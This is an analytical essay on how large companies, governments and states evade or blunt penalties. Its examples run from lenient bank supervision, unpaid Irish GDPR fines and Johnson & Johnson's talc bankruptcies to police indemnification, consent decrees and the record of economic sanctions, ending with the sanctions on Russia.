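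Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and the states partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The difference was greatest in ratings of a bank's management, which leave the most room for judgement. After federal inspections, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans. They did not slow their new lending, so the stricter supervision did not obviously harm borrowers in the short term.

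Leniency seems to have delayed action against weak banks. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay the government money they received during the crisis. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later. These are correlations. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that the best number of troubled banks is above zero, since banks have to take some risks.

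The supervisors' leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy than with favours to banks. It was about half again as high when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, presumably because officials did not want to close banks in a recession. States that spent less on training were also more lenient. The study found no support for the revolving-door explanation, since examiners in lenient states were less likely to move into finance. But it used the share of examiners who found jobs in finance to measure both their skill and their temptation to do favours. If skill made examiners tougher and temptation made them more lenient, the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

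Relative to federal supervisors, state supervisors were about 30% more lenient towards banks that were one standard deviation larger. This is some of the best direct evidence that larger firms are treated more leniently, but there are several possible reasons for it. Large banks pay higher fees to the state, employ more local people and are harder to understand. They can also leave their state supervisor more easily, because changing a charter costs about the same for any bank and so matters less to a large one. During the study period, JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor moved their main bank from a federal to a state charter and back again.

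It is less certain that banks choose their supervisors for leniency. More banks started up in or relocated to states with lenient supervisors, but those states may have attracted them for other reasons. State officials disputed the research, and their professional association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2012), sent the researchers formal comments on an early version. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, one official complained of bias because two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve system, one of the supervisors the research found to be tough. That concern about motives is reasonable, but it does not explain why the same banks' ratings would change with the inspector.

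### Fines that Ireland has not collected

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the privacy regulator of the country where it has its main EU base. A company can therefore choose its main regulator by choosing where to locate. Google, Meta, TikTok and many other technology companies have their main EU base in Ireland. Most of them settled there well before 2018, largely because of low corporate taxes, so they are very unlikely to have chosen Ireland for its enforcement of the GDPR. The arrangement still made the regulator of one small country responsible for some of the world's largest companies.

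*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) reports an argument by Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, that large corporations cross borders easily while enforcement is split among many small agencies without enough resources. Neither Veitch nor Nemitz offers data for this. The GDPR was partly meant to fix the problem by letting one regulator act for the whole EU, but this works only if that regulator is willing and able to act.

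Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed more in fines than any other privacy regulator in Europe, partly because other countries' regulators intervened. A survey by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) put Ireland's total fines under the GDPR at €4.04 billion in January 2026, compared with €1.1 billion for France in second place. Ireland had imposed eight of the ten largest fines, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer*. Other countries' regulators can object to a draft Irish decision, and a joint European board settles the dispute. In December 2020 Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, and the board's ruling the next year led to a fine of €225 million. In 2023 the board made Ireland fine Meta €1.2 billion, although the Irish regulator had not wanted to fine it at all.

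Collecting the fines has gone much worse. The Data Protection Commission publishes a list of its fines that shows which have been paid. In the April 2026 list, payment differs sharply by type of offender.

| Who received the fine | Number of fines | Amount imposed | Amount collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 13 | €4,035 million | €17.5 million | 0.4% |
| All others, such as banks, councils and health services | 22 | €3.3 million | €2.6 million | 79% |

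Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed more than €530 million in fines in 2025 and had collected €125,000 by January 2026 (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026). The amount collected matches a single fine on a public education body in Dublin. By September 2026, the regulator's fines since 2018 totalled about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

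Irish law explains most of the gap. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, so the regulator cannot collect it during an appeal. An appeal that costs €1 million is worth trying against a €225 million fine even with a 1% chance of success, but it would cost far more than a €40,000 fine. The pattern may therefore depend more on the size of the fine than on the power of the company. Meta paid a €17 million fine from 2022, and Twitter paid €450,000, while every fine above €17 million was under appeal.

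The courts may eventually uphold the unpaid fines, but even then the delay benefits the companies. WhatsApp's appeal has lasted more than five years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, paying a €225 million fine five years late is equivalent to paying about €160 million on time.

Investigations also add years. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million for how it handled people's location data between May 2018 and February 2020. The inquiry took more than six and a half years. Google challenged the fine that November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). If its appeal takes as long as WhatsApp's, it will not pay until the 2030s for conduct that began in 2018. The regulator also ordered Google to change its practices within six months, which could affect the company more than a fine paid years later.

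### Bankruptcy for a company that is not bankrupt

Companies that face lawsuits instead of fines have tried to choose a more convenient court. They can keep a dangerous business in a subsidiary with few assets from the start, or separate off the liabilities after the harm through a manoeuvre known as the "Texas two-step". Texas law lets a company divide itself in two and decide which half gets which assets and debts. One new company takes the business, and the other takes the lawsuits and files for bankruptcy. The bankruptcy pauses the lawsuits and moves them to a single court, while the profitable business keeps operating.

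Johnson & Johnson (J&J), the American healthcare company, tried this with claims, which it denies, that its talc-based baby powder had caused cancer. In October 2021 it put the claims of about 38,000 people into a new subsidiary called LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. J&J and its consumer business promised to fund LTL up to the value of the consumer business, which was at least $61.5 billion. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the bankruptcy case dismissed. It reasoned that LTL was not in financial distress because it had a right to so much money, and so did not belong in bankruptcy court.

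J&J's subsidiary LTL filed for bankruptcy a second time in April 2023, about two hours after its first case formally ended, with less financial backing and an offer of $8.9 billion to settle the claims. A judge dismissed that case in July, again because LTL was not in financial distress. In September 2024 another subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed in Texas with a settlement plan that J&J said most claimants supported. The judge there rejected the plan in March 2025 because he found serious flaws in how lawyers had collected the claimants' votes and thought the plan protected too many other companies from lawsuits. J&J decided to return to fighting the claims in ordinary courts.

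If a solvent company using this manoeuvre promises its subsidiary enough money to pay the victims, the subsidiary is not in distress and a court may throw out the case. If it promises too little, the victims can argue that it moved the debts to cheat them. J&J ran into the first problem because it could afford to promise enough. Its three attempts failed, but they still stopped most talc trials for nearly two years, and a delay like that can benefit a defendant.

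J&J argued that bankruptcy would treat victims more equally than jury trials, where some win enormous awards and others get nothing. The argument has some merit, since 22 women won $4.7 billion in one trial, which an appeals court later cut to about $2.1 billion, while other juries found for the company. But claimants in an ordinary bankruptcy accept less because the debtor cannot pay everyone, and J&J could. The result also depends on the court. Georgia-Pacific, a large maker of paper and building products, used a similar division in 2017 to move its asbestos claims into a subsidiary, and courts in North Carolina have let that bankruptcy continue for years. The manoeuvre attracts companies with a valuable business to protect and claims large enough to justify the legal costs, so small firms have little use for it.

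### Help from the home government

The largest companies may also have a government that defends them against foreign regulators. In April 2025 the EU fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restricts how the largest technology platforms treat competitors and customers. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. President Donald Trump had already threatened tariffs against countries that penalised American technology companies, and after the Google fine he threatened a trade investigation.

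Despite the threats, the EU fined Google another €890 million on 23 July 2026. The European Commission objected to how Google ranked search results and to "anti-steering", meaning limits on app makers' ability to direct customers to offers elsewhere (Campbell, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*). The day after the fine, Trump announced an investigation of the EU's trade practices. He said that the penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). American lawmakers had asked him for such an investigation days earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

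An American investigation can lead to tariffs, but only the Commission or the EU's courts can cancel a European fine. Apple and Meta challenged their 2025 fines in court, and Google said it would do the same over its advertising fine, so the companies are relying on judges as well as on their president. Google's spokesman also said the company appreciated the administration's engagement.

Pressure may still have made fines smaller or delayed them. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's yearly worldwide revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has yearly revenue of more than $350 billion, so the July fine of about $1 billion was less than 3% of the maximum. The Commission may have wanted to avoid a trade war, or it may have thought the violation did not deserve a larger fine. Reuters reported in 2025 that the EU's trade commissioner had held up the advertising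 fine while Europe waited for the US to cut its tariffs on cars. The fine followed within days, so if the report was right, the threat delayed it only briefly.

Canada gave way more quickly than the EU. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its planned tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. This was a tax and not a penalty, but the difference probably has more to do with trade. Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the US, while the EU has a larger economy and many other customers. A foreign regulator's ability to punish a company therefore depends partly on whether the company's government would retaliate, which few small companies could expect, and on how well the regulator's own country could withstand it.

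### Customers who cannot move

Regulators of large markets have some power of their own that companies find hard to escape. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and in her 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. A company that wants to sell to Europe's 450 million consumers has to follow European rules, even if it moves its headquarters or its money elsewhere. If making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two, it may follow those rules everywhere.

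Bradford lists five conditions for this to happen. The market must be large, its government must be able to enforce rules, that government must want strict rules, the rules must cover something that cannot easily move, and companies must find it impractical to follow different rules in different places. Phone chargers meet the last condition well. After the EU decided to require a common charging socket, Apple adopted it for new iPhones worldwide in 2023.

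Software is much easier to divide by country, which limits the effect on technology companies. When the Digital Markets Act required Apple to let iPhone users install apps from rival stores, Apple did so in the EU but not everywhere else. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Australia from its Irish company to its American one. Those users lost the protection of European law, and Facebook reduced the number of people over whom European regulators could fine it.

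Even where the Brussels effect leads companies to adopt a rule, they may not obey it fully or pay when they break it. Google has changed many of its products to comply with the GDPR, but will still have to pay Ireland €403 million if its challenge fails. Regulators can, however, withhold access to the market. A company that depends on European customers will usually pay a fine it cannot overturn in court, because refusing could cost it far more.

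Large companies can be easier to regulate than small ones because they depend more on the regulator's market. When the GDPR took effect, the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune blocked readers in Europe instead of adapting their websites, because they had few customers there. Google and Meta, which earned billions of euros from Europeans, kept operating there.

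## Governments as defendants under their own law

The usual penalties are weaker against a government, partly because it can write the law under which people sue it. A company that wants a milder regulator has to lobby for one or move. A government also pays whatever it loses with taxpayers' money, which weakens the penalties even when a victim wins in court.

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody may sue a state without its consent. Most governments now consent to some lawsuits. The United States did so for ordinary negligence in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but Congress kept immunity for harm that follows from officials' policy choices, and it ruled out punitive damages. American states keep most of their immunity in federal court. Cities lack this immunity, but anyone who sues a city for violating the Constitution must show that the violation came from the city's own policy,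 practice or custom. A company, by contrast, is liable for most of the harm its employees do at work.

Victims therefore often sue the official instead, but officials have a separate protection called official immunity. Judges and prosecutors have absolute immunity for their core work. Police officers have qualified immunity and owe damages only if they broke "clearly established" law. The Supreme Court adopted this standard partly because it feared that officers who could lose their savings in a lawsuit would hesitate to do their jobs.

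### Who pays when a police officer loses

American police officers have little reason to fear paying damages themselves, because their employers pay nearly all of the money on their behalf, a practice called indemnification. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz studied lawsuits from 2006 to 2011 against 44 of the largest American police agencies and 37 smaller ones. In the large agencies, plaintiffs won or settled about 9,225 civil rights cases for more than $730 million, of which officers paid 0.02%. In the smaller agencies, officers paid nothing.

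Governments paid on behalf of police officers even where a law or policy forbade it, and even when they had dismissed or prosecuted the officer. Some government lawyers threatened not to pay for an officer, which pushes a plaintiff to accept less, and then paid anyway. Nearly all the officers who contributed their own money worked in New York, where the median payment was $2,125, according to Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014). The only officer who paid an entire settlement was off duty when his dog attacked someone.

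If officers do not pay, lawsuits might still deter misconduct by costing their department money. *How Governments Pay* (Schwartz 2016) traced lawsuit payments in 100 cities, counties and states. Of the 62 largest agencies, 26 paid nothing toward the lawsuits against them. The other 36 contributed, but often without losing any money they could have spent elsewhere. For example, a city may give its police a sum for lawsuits, forbid them to spend any savings on something else, and cover the excess when the sum runs out. After allowing for such arrangements, Schwartz found that lawsuits had no financial effect on at least 60% of the largest agencies. These agencies employed more than two thirds of the officers in the 62.

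Payments can also come long after the misconduct. New York City spent more than $117 million on police misconduct lawsuits in 2025, including multimillion-dollar payments for overturned convictions, according to The Guardian's *Police misconduct cost New York City taxpayers more than $117m in 2025* (2026). Such convictions are often decades old, and many of the officers responsible will have retired.

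### Votes and money

Making police departments pay their own judgments may not deter them, because governments respond to political rather than market incentives, as Levinson (2000) argues in *Making Government Pay*. A mayor does not pay the judgment herself, just as a corporate manager does not pay a fine that falls on shareholders. She has a reason to avoid a judgment only if it would lose her votes or take money from something her voters want.

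Suppose a city of 100,000 households adopts an aggressive policing programme. It is worth $50 a year to each of 60,000 households and nothing to the rest, or $3 million in total. It also does $4 million of harm, and courts make the city compensate the victims in full. A firm that gained $3 million and paid $4 million would stop. But if all households pay equal taxes, the judgments cost each one $40, so the majority who benefit from the programme still come out $10 ahead per household.

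In general, damages deter a government that serves only its majority if

p × D ≥ G/t,

where p is the probability of having to pay, D is the damages, G is the majority's gain and t is the share of taxes the majority pays. In the example t is 0.6, so even certain damages would have to reach $5 million. The less tax the majority pays, the weaker the deterrent.

Levinson's critics reply that a lawsuit can lose politicians votes as well as cost the government money. Large payouts attract publicity, and in Los Angeles County several years of them led to a special commission on the sheriff's department. Settlements also use up money that politicians wanted for other things. Lawsuits can reveal misconduct that a department's leaders did not know about.

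These replies are plausible, but each has a weakness. Budget pressure may fall on the wrong people. Chicago apparently cut back its screening for lead paint to help pay for police lawsuits, which hurt families with little political power rather than the police. Information helps only if someone uses it, and Schwartz found in earlier research that police agencies rarely collect and analyse information about their officers from lawsuits. Publicity probably works best where the majority already disapproves of the conduct.

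Researchers also cannot test these replies by checking whether payouts fall. *Is Police Behavior Getting Worse?* examined 23 years of claims against roughly 350 police agencies that used the same insurer. Over the most recent decade, lawsuits and payouts rose while the number of insurance claims fell. Police may have behaved better while juries and lawyers became less tolerant of misconduct.

### Public and private plants under the same rules

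Pollution law allows a more direct comparison, because public bodies and private companies run similar plants under the same rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared the two groups' records under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. The data covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities from 2001 to 2011 (Government Executive, 2015).

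| | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| **Power plants and hospitals (air)** | |
| Out of compliance | 9% more likely |
| High-priority violation | 20% more likely |
| Punished in some way after a violation | 1% less likely |
| Fined after a violation | 20% less likely |
| **Water utilities (drinking water)** | |
| Health violations | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
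| Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

Public managers find it harder than private ones to pay for compliance. A private utility can often charge its customers for a new filter, but a public one needs politicians to approve higher charges, and they may prefer to keep bills low until after an election.

Regulators have several reasons to go easier on other governments. They may depend on the offender for an essential service, or see its managers as fellow public servants. A city can appeal to legislators as well as judges, so a penalty against it is less likely to survive. Fining it also takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. Nor can regulators credibly threaten closure. As Teodoro and Konisky (2015) write in *Environmental Regulation*, the EPA "could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business".

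Leniency probably explains only part of the difference in violations. Regulators were just 3% less likely to take formal action against a public water utility than a private one, which is too small a gap to account for 29% more monitoring violations. The cost and politics of compliance, or older pipes, may matter more. The two political scientists suggest subsidies, stronger leadership and privatisation as well as tougher enforcement.

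Another study suggests that public bodies respond to enforcement better than this record implies. The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson followed 1,787 government-owned and 728 private facilities that discharged wastewater in six states between 1997 and 2016. Violations fell at the government-owned facilities after an enforcement action, but there was no detectable drop at the private ones, according to the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. City sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities did, but they also received more enforcement actions and were more diligent about reporting.

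The findings are compatible, because public plants can violate more often on average and still improve more after a penalty. One possible explanation for the greater improvement, which the study does not test, is that a formal citation helps a plant's manager persuade the city council to approve a new filter. If so, enforcement works on public bodies partly through politics, as Levinson would expect, and the size of the fine may not matter much.

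### Insurers that can close a police department

Small towns usually cannot pay a large judgment, so they buy insurance or share the risk with other towns in a pool. The insurer then has its own money at stake. An Idaho pool told the counties it covered to adopt eight rules for their jails, including one requiring at least two officers on duty at all times. It would cut cover from $3 million to $1 million for counties that refused. Of the 44 counties, 36 complied, and most of the others seem to have lacked the staff or buildings to do so.

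An insurer can also refuse to cover a department, which may force it to close, whereas a fine on a large city carries no such risk. Schwartz found four small forces, with between two and 60 officers, that closed after losing their insurance or facing much higher premiums. The largest, in Maywood, California, closed in 2010, and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department took over its patrols. Residents thus went from a force that an insurer could close to one of the largest in the country, which spent about 1.4% of its budget on lawsuits.

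Pressure from insurers probably works best on mid-sized towns. Large cities insure themselves, and the smallest towns pay premiums too low to justify much attention from an insurer, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016). Changing a written policy also may not change what officers do. The LPE Project notes that the scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have questioned the evidence that insurers reform the police.

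*Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* (Clark 2026) offers one of the few tests of whether liability deters governments. Vallejo, California, belonged to an insurance pool that set each city's contribution mainly by its payroll, so misconduct cost the city little extra. By 2017 Vallejo's liabilities were 266% of the expected level. The pool decided to make it pay the first $2.5 million of each claim, up from $500,000, and the city left in July 2018 for insurance priced closer to its own record. Its yearly contribution more than doubled to $853,000, and it hired a risk manager.

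About eight months later, Vallejo's police began to solve roughly 30 more violent crimes a month than Clark predicted from the records of other Californian agencies. They had previously solved about 34 a month. Outside complaints against officers fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while investigations started by the department rose from six to 12.

Clark had no good monthly data on misconduct, and solving crimes is at best an indirect sign of it. Some of the rise in solved crimes may be a recovery from a bad year, because Vallejo had been solving fewer crimes than predicted in the year before the switch, although Clark thinks this dip makes his estimate conservative. There may also have been more crimes to solve. Clark estimates both reported violent crime and solved crime for five of the months after the improvement began. In three of them, the rise in reported violent crime was at least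 three quarters as large as the rise in solved crime, though the crime estimates are very uncertain. The fall in complaints is encouraging, but it covers one city and two years.

### Orders that courts cannot carry out alone

A court can also order a government to change its conduct, which avoids having to work out how large a payment would deter it. Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to investigate police forces for a pattern of unlawful conduct. If it finds one, it usually negotiates reforms. The strongest form of agreement is a consent decree, which a judge can enforce and an independent monitor oversees.

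A federal investigation alone can change what police officers do. In *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, Romaine Campbell (2025) studied Seattle, where federal officials investigated the police in 2011 for excessive force and racial bias. Officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative during the investigation, before anyone had ordered a change. Serious crime did not detectably rise, and Campbell can rule out an increase of more than 2% to 3%. He had no data on complaints, so he cannot say whether officers behaved better in the stops they still made. Investigations may have worse effects elsewhere, as Campbell cites research by Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer that found crime rose after investigations that followed viral incidents of police violence.

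Consent decrees seem to work better with court oversight. In a study of more than 900 police departments, *Consent decrees can reduce the number of police-related killings*, Goh linked decrees to a 29% fall in killings by police, but only when a court had appointed a monitor. The Justice Department picks departments with bad records, and some might have improved anyway. Still, the study looks at deaths, which few studies of payouts or insurance measure. PORAC, a California police association, objects in *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026) that decrees often last a decade or more and measure compliance with procedures instead of results. PORAC represents the officers whom decrees restrain, but its complaint about length has some basis, since Seattle's decree began in 2012 and was still in force in October 2024.

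Courts also depend on the executive to bring these cases and keep pursuing them. Law360's *Trump DOJ's Shift Threatens To Upend Police Reform* reports that Democratic administrations have tended to favour consent decrees and Republican ones to avoid them. NU Political Review's *When Oversight Ends* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Trump administration moved to drop investigations in Phoenix, Memphis and Oklahoma City and abandoned agreements with Louisville and Minneapolis. Harmeet Dhillon, the official in charge, argued that decrees take control of policing away from local communities. Minneapolis remained bound by a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, so it still faced some pressure from the state.

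A court has even less power over a legislature that controls the money. In 2015 Washington State's supreme court began fining the state $100,000 a day for failing to fund its schools as its constitution requires. The judges could not seize the money, and the fine mounted for almost three years. The legislature eventually added billions of dollars to the school budget and set aside about $105 million for education to cover the fine. The fine came to $36.5 million a year, far less than the spending it was meant to force, so legislators must have complied mainly for other reasons, such as respect for the court or the wishes of parents who vote.

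### Elections, personal penalties and grants

Brazil provides some of the best evidence on whether elections restrain officials. From 2003 its federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors who could run for re-election misused 27% less of this money than mayors in their last permitted term. A later study by the two and Eric Avis found that being audited reduced future corruption by 8%. They attributed most of that reduction to the fear of legal action and other consequences outside elections. Votes therefore restrain officials, as Levinson argues, but so does the threat of personal punishment.

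American prosecutors seldom carry out that threat against the police. Only 21 officers faced charges of murder or manslaughter in 2021, according to Mikdash (2023), which is too few to show what such charges deter. Studies of milder personal penalties have had mixed results. Mikdash found that internal discipline, even suspension, did not change how often officers used force. But in Chicago, Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach found that officers committed less misconduct after investigators upheld a complaint against them, according to Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*. Ba and Rivera, in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, found that serious complaints in Chicago also fell, without a rise in crime, after memos from the police union led officers to watch their own conduct. Officers in some places may therefore respond to a personal risk much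 smaller than prison.

A higher level of government can also threaten to withhold money. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but Southern officials resisted and the federal government did little to enforce the ruling. Ten years later, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. Congress barred federal funds for segregated schools in 1964 and greatly increased the money available in 1965. The economist Elizabeth Cascio and her colleagues found that districts with more money at risk were more likely to desegregate, but they did only enough to keep the money. Later court orders produced more integration. The grants still reduced the courts' work, because districts with more to lose were less likely to need an order.

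## Sanctions and international rulings against states

Southern school districts gave way partly because a higher government controlled money they wanted. Countries have no government above them. When a country breaks international law, only other countries or an international court can punish it, and the court has no police and relies on those same countries to carry out its rulings.

Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue in *Law for States* that constitutional law has the same weakness as international law, since a supreme court has no army or budget to force a president or legislature to obey. James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, feared that a bill of rights would be a "parchment barrier" against a determined majority. He hoped instead to give each branch of government a selfish reason to resist the others. When international law works, it is also mostly because states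 have their own reasons to follow it.

### What takes the place of an enforcer

One such reason is reciprocity. Two countries that agree to cut tariffs both gain over time, but each could do better this year by keeping its own tariff high while the other's is low. Suppose cheating brings a country a single gain of T, cooperation is worth C a year more to it than a trade war, and the other country would respond to cheating with a trade war lasting n years. Cheating does not pay if

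T ≤ C(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

where δ is what a dollar received next year is worth today. If T is $10 billion, C is $4 billion and δ is 0.95, the threat of a three-year trade war is enough and the threat of a two-year one is not.

The condition also shows why reciprocity restrains large countries less. A large country loses little when a small one stops trading with it, so C is tiny and even an endless trade war may be too weak a threat. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau, quoted by Goldsmith and Levinson, thought no system of enforcement could be more primitive, because enforcement depends on the victim's strength relative to the violator's. Some rules, however, need no punishment, because once two countries have settled on a border or a communications standard, neither usually gains by departing from it.

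A state that breaks an agreement can be punished by more than the original victim, because its damaged reputation may make other states reluctant to sign the next one. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of the treaty that restricted American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. Without the treaty, the United States would have answered a new Soviet system with one of its own or some similar move. If the Soviet Union had built the same system in breach of the treaty, it would have endangered cooperation on everything else.

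A country's own courts can also enforce international law if the country has made a treaty part of its domestic law, but they may decline to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had to review the cases of about 50 Mexicans on death row whom officials had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that neither the ruling nor his instruction bound them without a law from Congress. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. Courts in other countries can rarely step in because foreign states usually have immunity there.

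### Willing compliance or easy promises

International lawyers often say that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes make a similar assumption but doubt that anyone could prove it. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan, and there is no obvious way to count how many acts of compliance that represents.

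Chayes and Chayes still think the assumption is reasonable. Governments have limited time, so officials follow an existing rule instead of repeatedly reassessing whether it is worthwhile. States also spend years negotiating treaties to suit their interests, and officials feel some obligation to keep them. On this view, most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or changed circumstances, and few are deliberate. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly and hard to organise, doubt that they work, and would rather improve monitoring, technical help and the settlement of disputes.

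Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that a good record of compliance may mean only that the treaties required little that states would not have done anyway. States choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect to break. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts to find out whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. Her district's orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals and still play as accurately as those in a district that made no cuts, but they may have switched to easier pieces.

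Downs and colleagues measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. The threat of a trade war lasting two periods can sustain a cut of 5%. Deeper cuts need longer threats, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even the threat of a permanent trade war is not enough. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and a 5% interest rate, but the finding that deeper cuts need longer threats is more general.

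One of Chayes and Chayes's own examples supports their critics. Members of the international whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

The dispute is difficult to settle because depth depends on what a state would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe. Both sides may be right about different agreements. A poor country that cannot measure its emissions needs help more than punishment, while a rich one that profits from breaking a demanding rule probably needs a threat. Powerful states complicate the question further because they have more influence over what the rules require. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, so complying with that part of it is much easier for the United States than for a country that wants its first bomb.

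### How often economic sanctions work

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or arms that countries use to make another country change its conduct. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of sanctions programmes in force rose from roughly 200 to 600 in the ten years or so to 2023. Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from 4% to more than half.

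The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They gave each case a score from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and another for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. In the 1990 edition of their study, 40 of 115 cases were successes, just over a third. In the third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the rate was about the same across 174 case studies.

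Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went back over the 40 successes and accepted five:

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |
| Genuine success | 5 |

Pape counted five successes in 115 cases, or about 4%. His treatment of force affects this rate most, since restoring the 18 cases he excluded because of force would raise it to 20%. Excluding them was right for his purpose, which was to find out what sanctions achieve on their own, but it doesn't show that sanctions contributed nothing in those cases. Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

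He also left out trade disputes, in which a country threatens tariffs to get better terms for its own exporters. Another data set, TIES, includes them. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its 1,412 cases, 48% of which concern only trade. A government may give way on a beef quota far more readily than on a war, so sanctions will probably appear more successful in a count that includes trade disputes.

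The larger difference is that TIES records threats, including 567 cases in which the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, imposed sanctions work about a quarter of the time, but an analysis of an earlier version of TIES, which also counted threats, found that targets changed their policies in more than half of cases.

Both figures can be true. Suppose a country threatens 100 others with sanctions. Forty give in immediately, and 15 of the remaining 60 yield after it sanctions them. The sanctions it imposed worked in 25% of cases, while threats and sanctions together worked in 55%. Countries that would have yielded to sanctions had good reason to yield to the threat, so the ones it actually sanctions are mostly the ones least willing to yield. Neither figure counts governments that never test a nuclear weapon because they expect sanctions.

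The measured success rate of sanctions also depends on whether unfinished cases are counted. The Global Sanctions Data Base covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Of the 455 that aimed to defend human rights, about 40% ended in total or partial success and another 40% were still in force, so the success rate among those that had ended was about two thirds. Both rates may be too high, because the database's measure of success relies largely on what the sanctioning governments announced, and a government that wants to drop its sanctions has an incentive to declare that they worked.

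### Strong targets and the case of Russia

If power protects states from punishment, sanctions should fail more often against strong targets. This is hard to test cleanly, mainly because countries tend to sanction smaller ones. Felbermayr and colleagues estimate that a very large economic advantage over the target raises the chance of a sanction by about one percentage point, from a base of 6%. The effect has been larger since the 1990s, while before the 1970s such an advantage slightly reduced the chance. A possible but unproven explanation is that small countries used to give in to threats from large ones before any sanctions began, but became more able to hold out as world trade opened up and they could find other partners.

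Indirect evidence is mixed. Threats of sanctions work better when the target expects a high cost, and the same embargo usually costs a large, varied economy a smaller share of its income. But researchers have not consistently found that sanctions already in force succeed more often when they cost the target more. The outcome depends on the cost relative to how much the target values the issue, and Pape argues that nationalism makes even weak states willing to endure great hardship. Governments can also shift the burden onto their domestic opponents.

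Russia is the strongest target of recent years. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Europe and their allies imposed the most comprehensive sanctions ever used against a major economy. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) estimates that trade between Russia and the countries sanctioning it fell by about 24% relative to its trade with others. The drop was largest for the United States and Canada and smallest for Britain and Japan. Trade with China, India and Turkey became cheaper for Russia, by more than the usual diversion of trade would explain. Yalcin and colleagues think this may have offset the losses or even left Russia better off, though they warn that wartime trade data are unreliable.

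China and India's combined share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from 26% in 2021 to close to 75% in early 2023. Few sanctioned states export something that other large countries want so much. Western governments also froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia could not avoid that penalty, but it was still fighting in Ukraine at the end of 2025.

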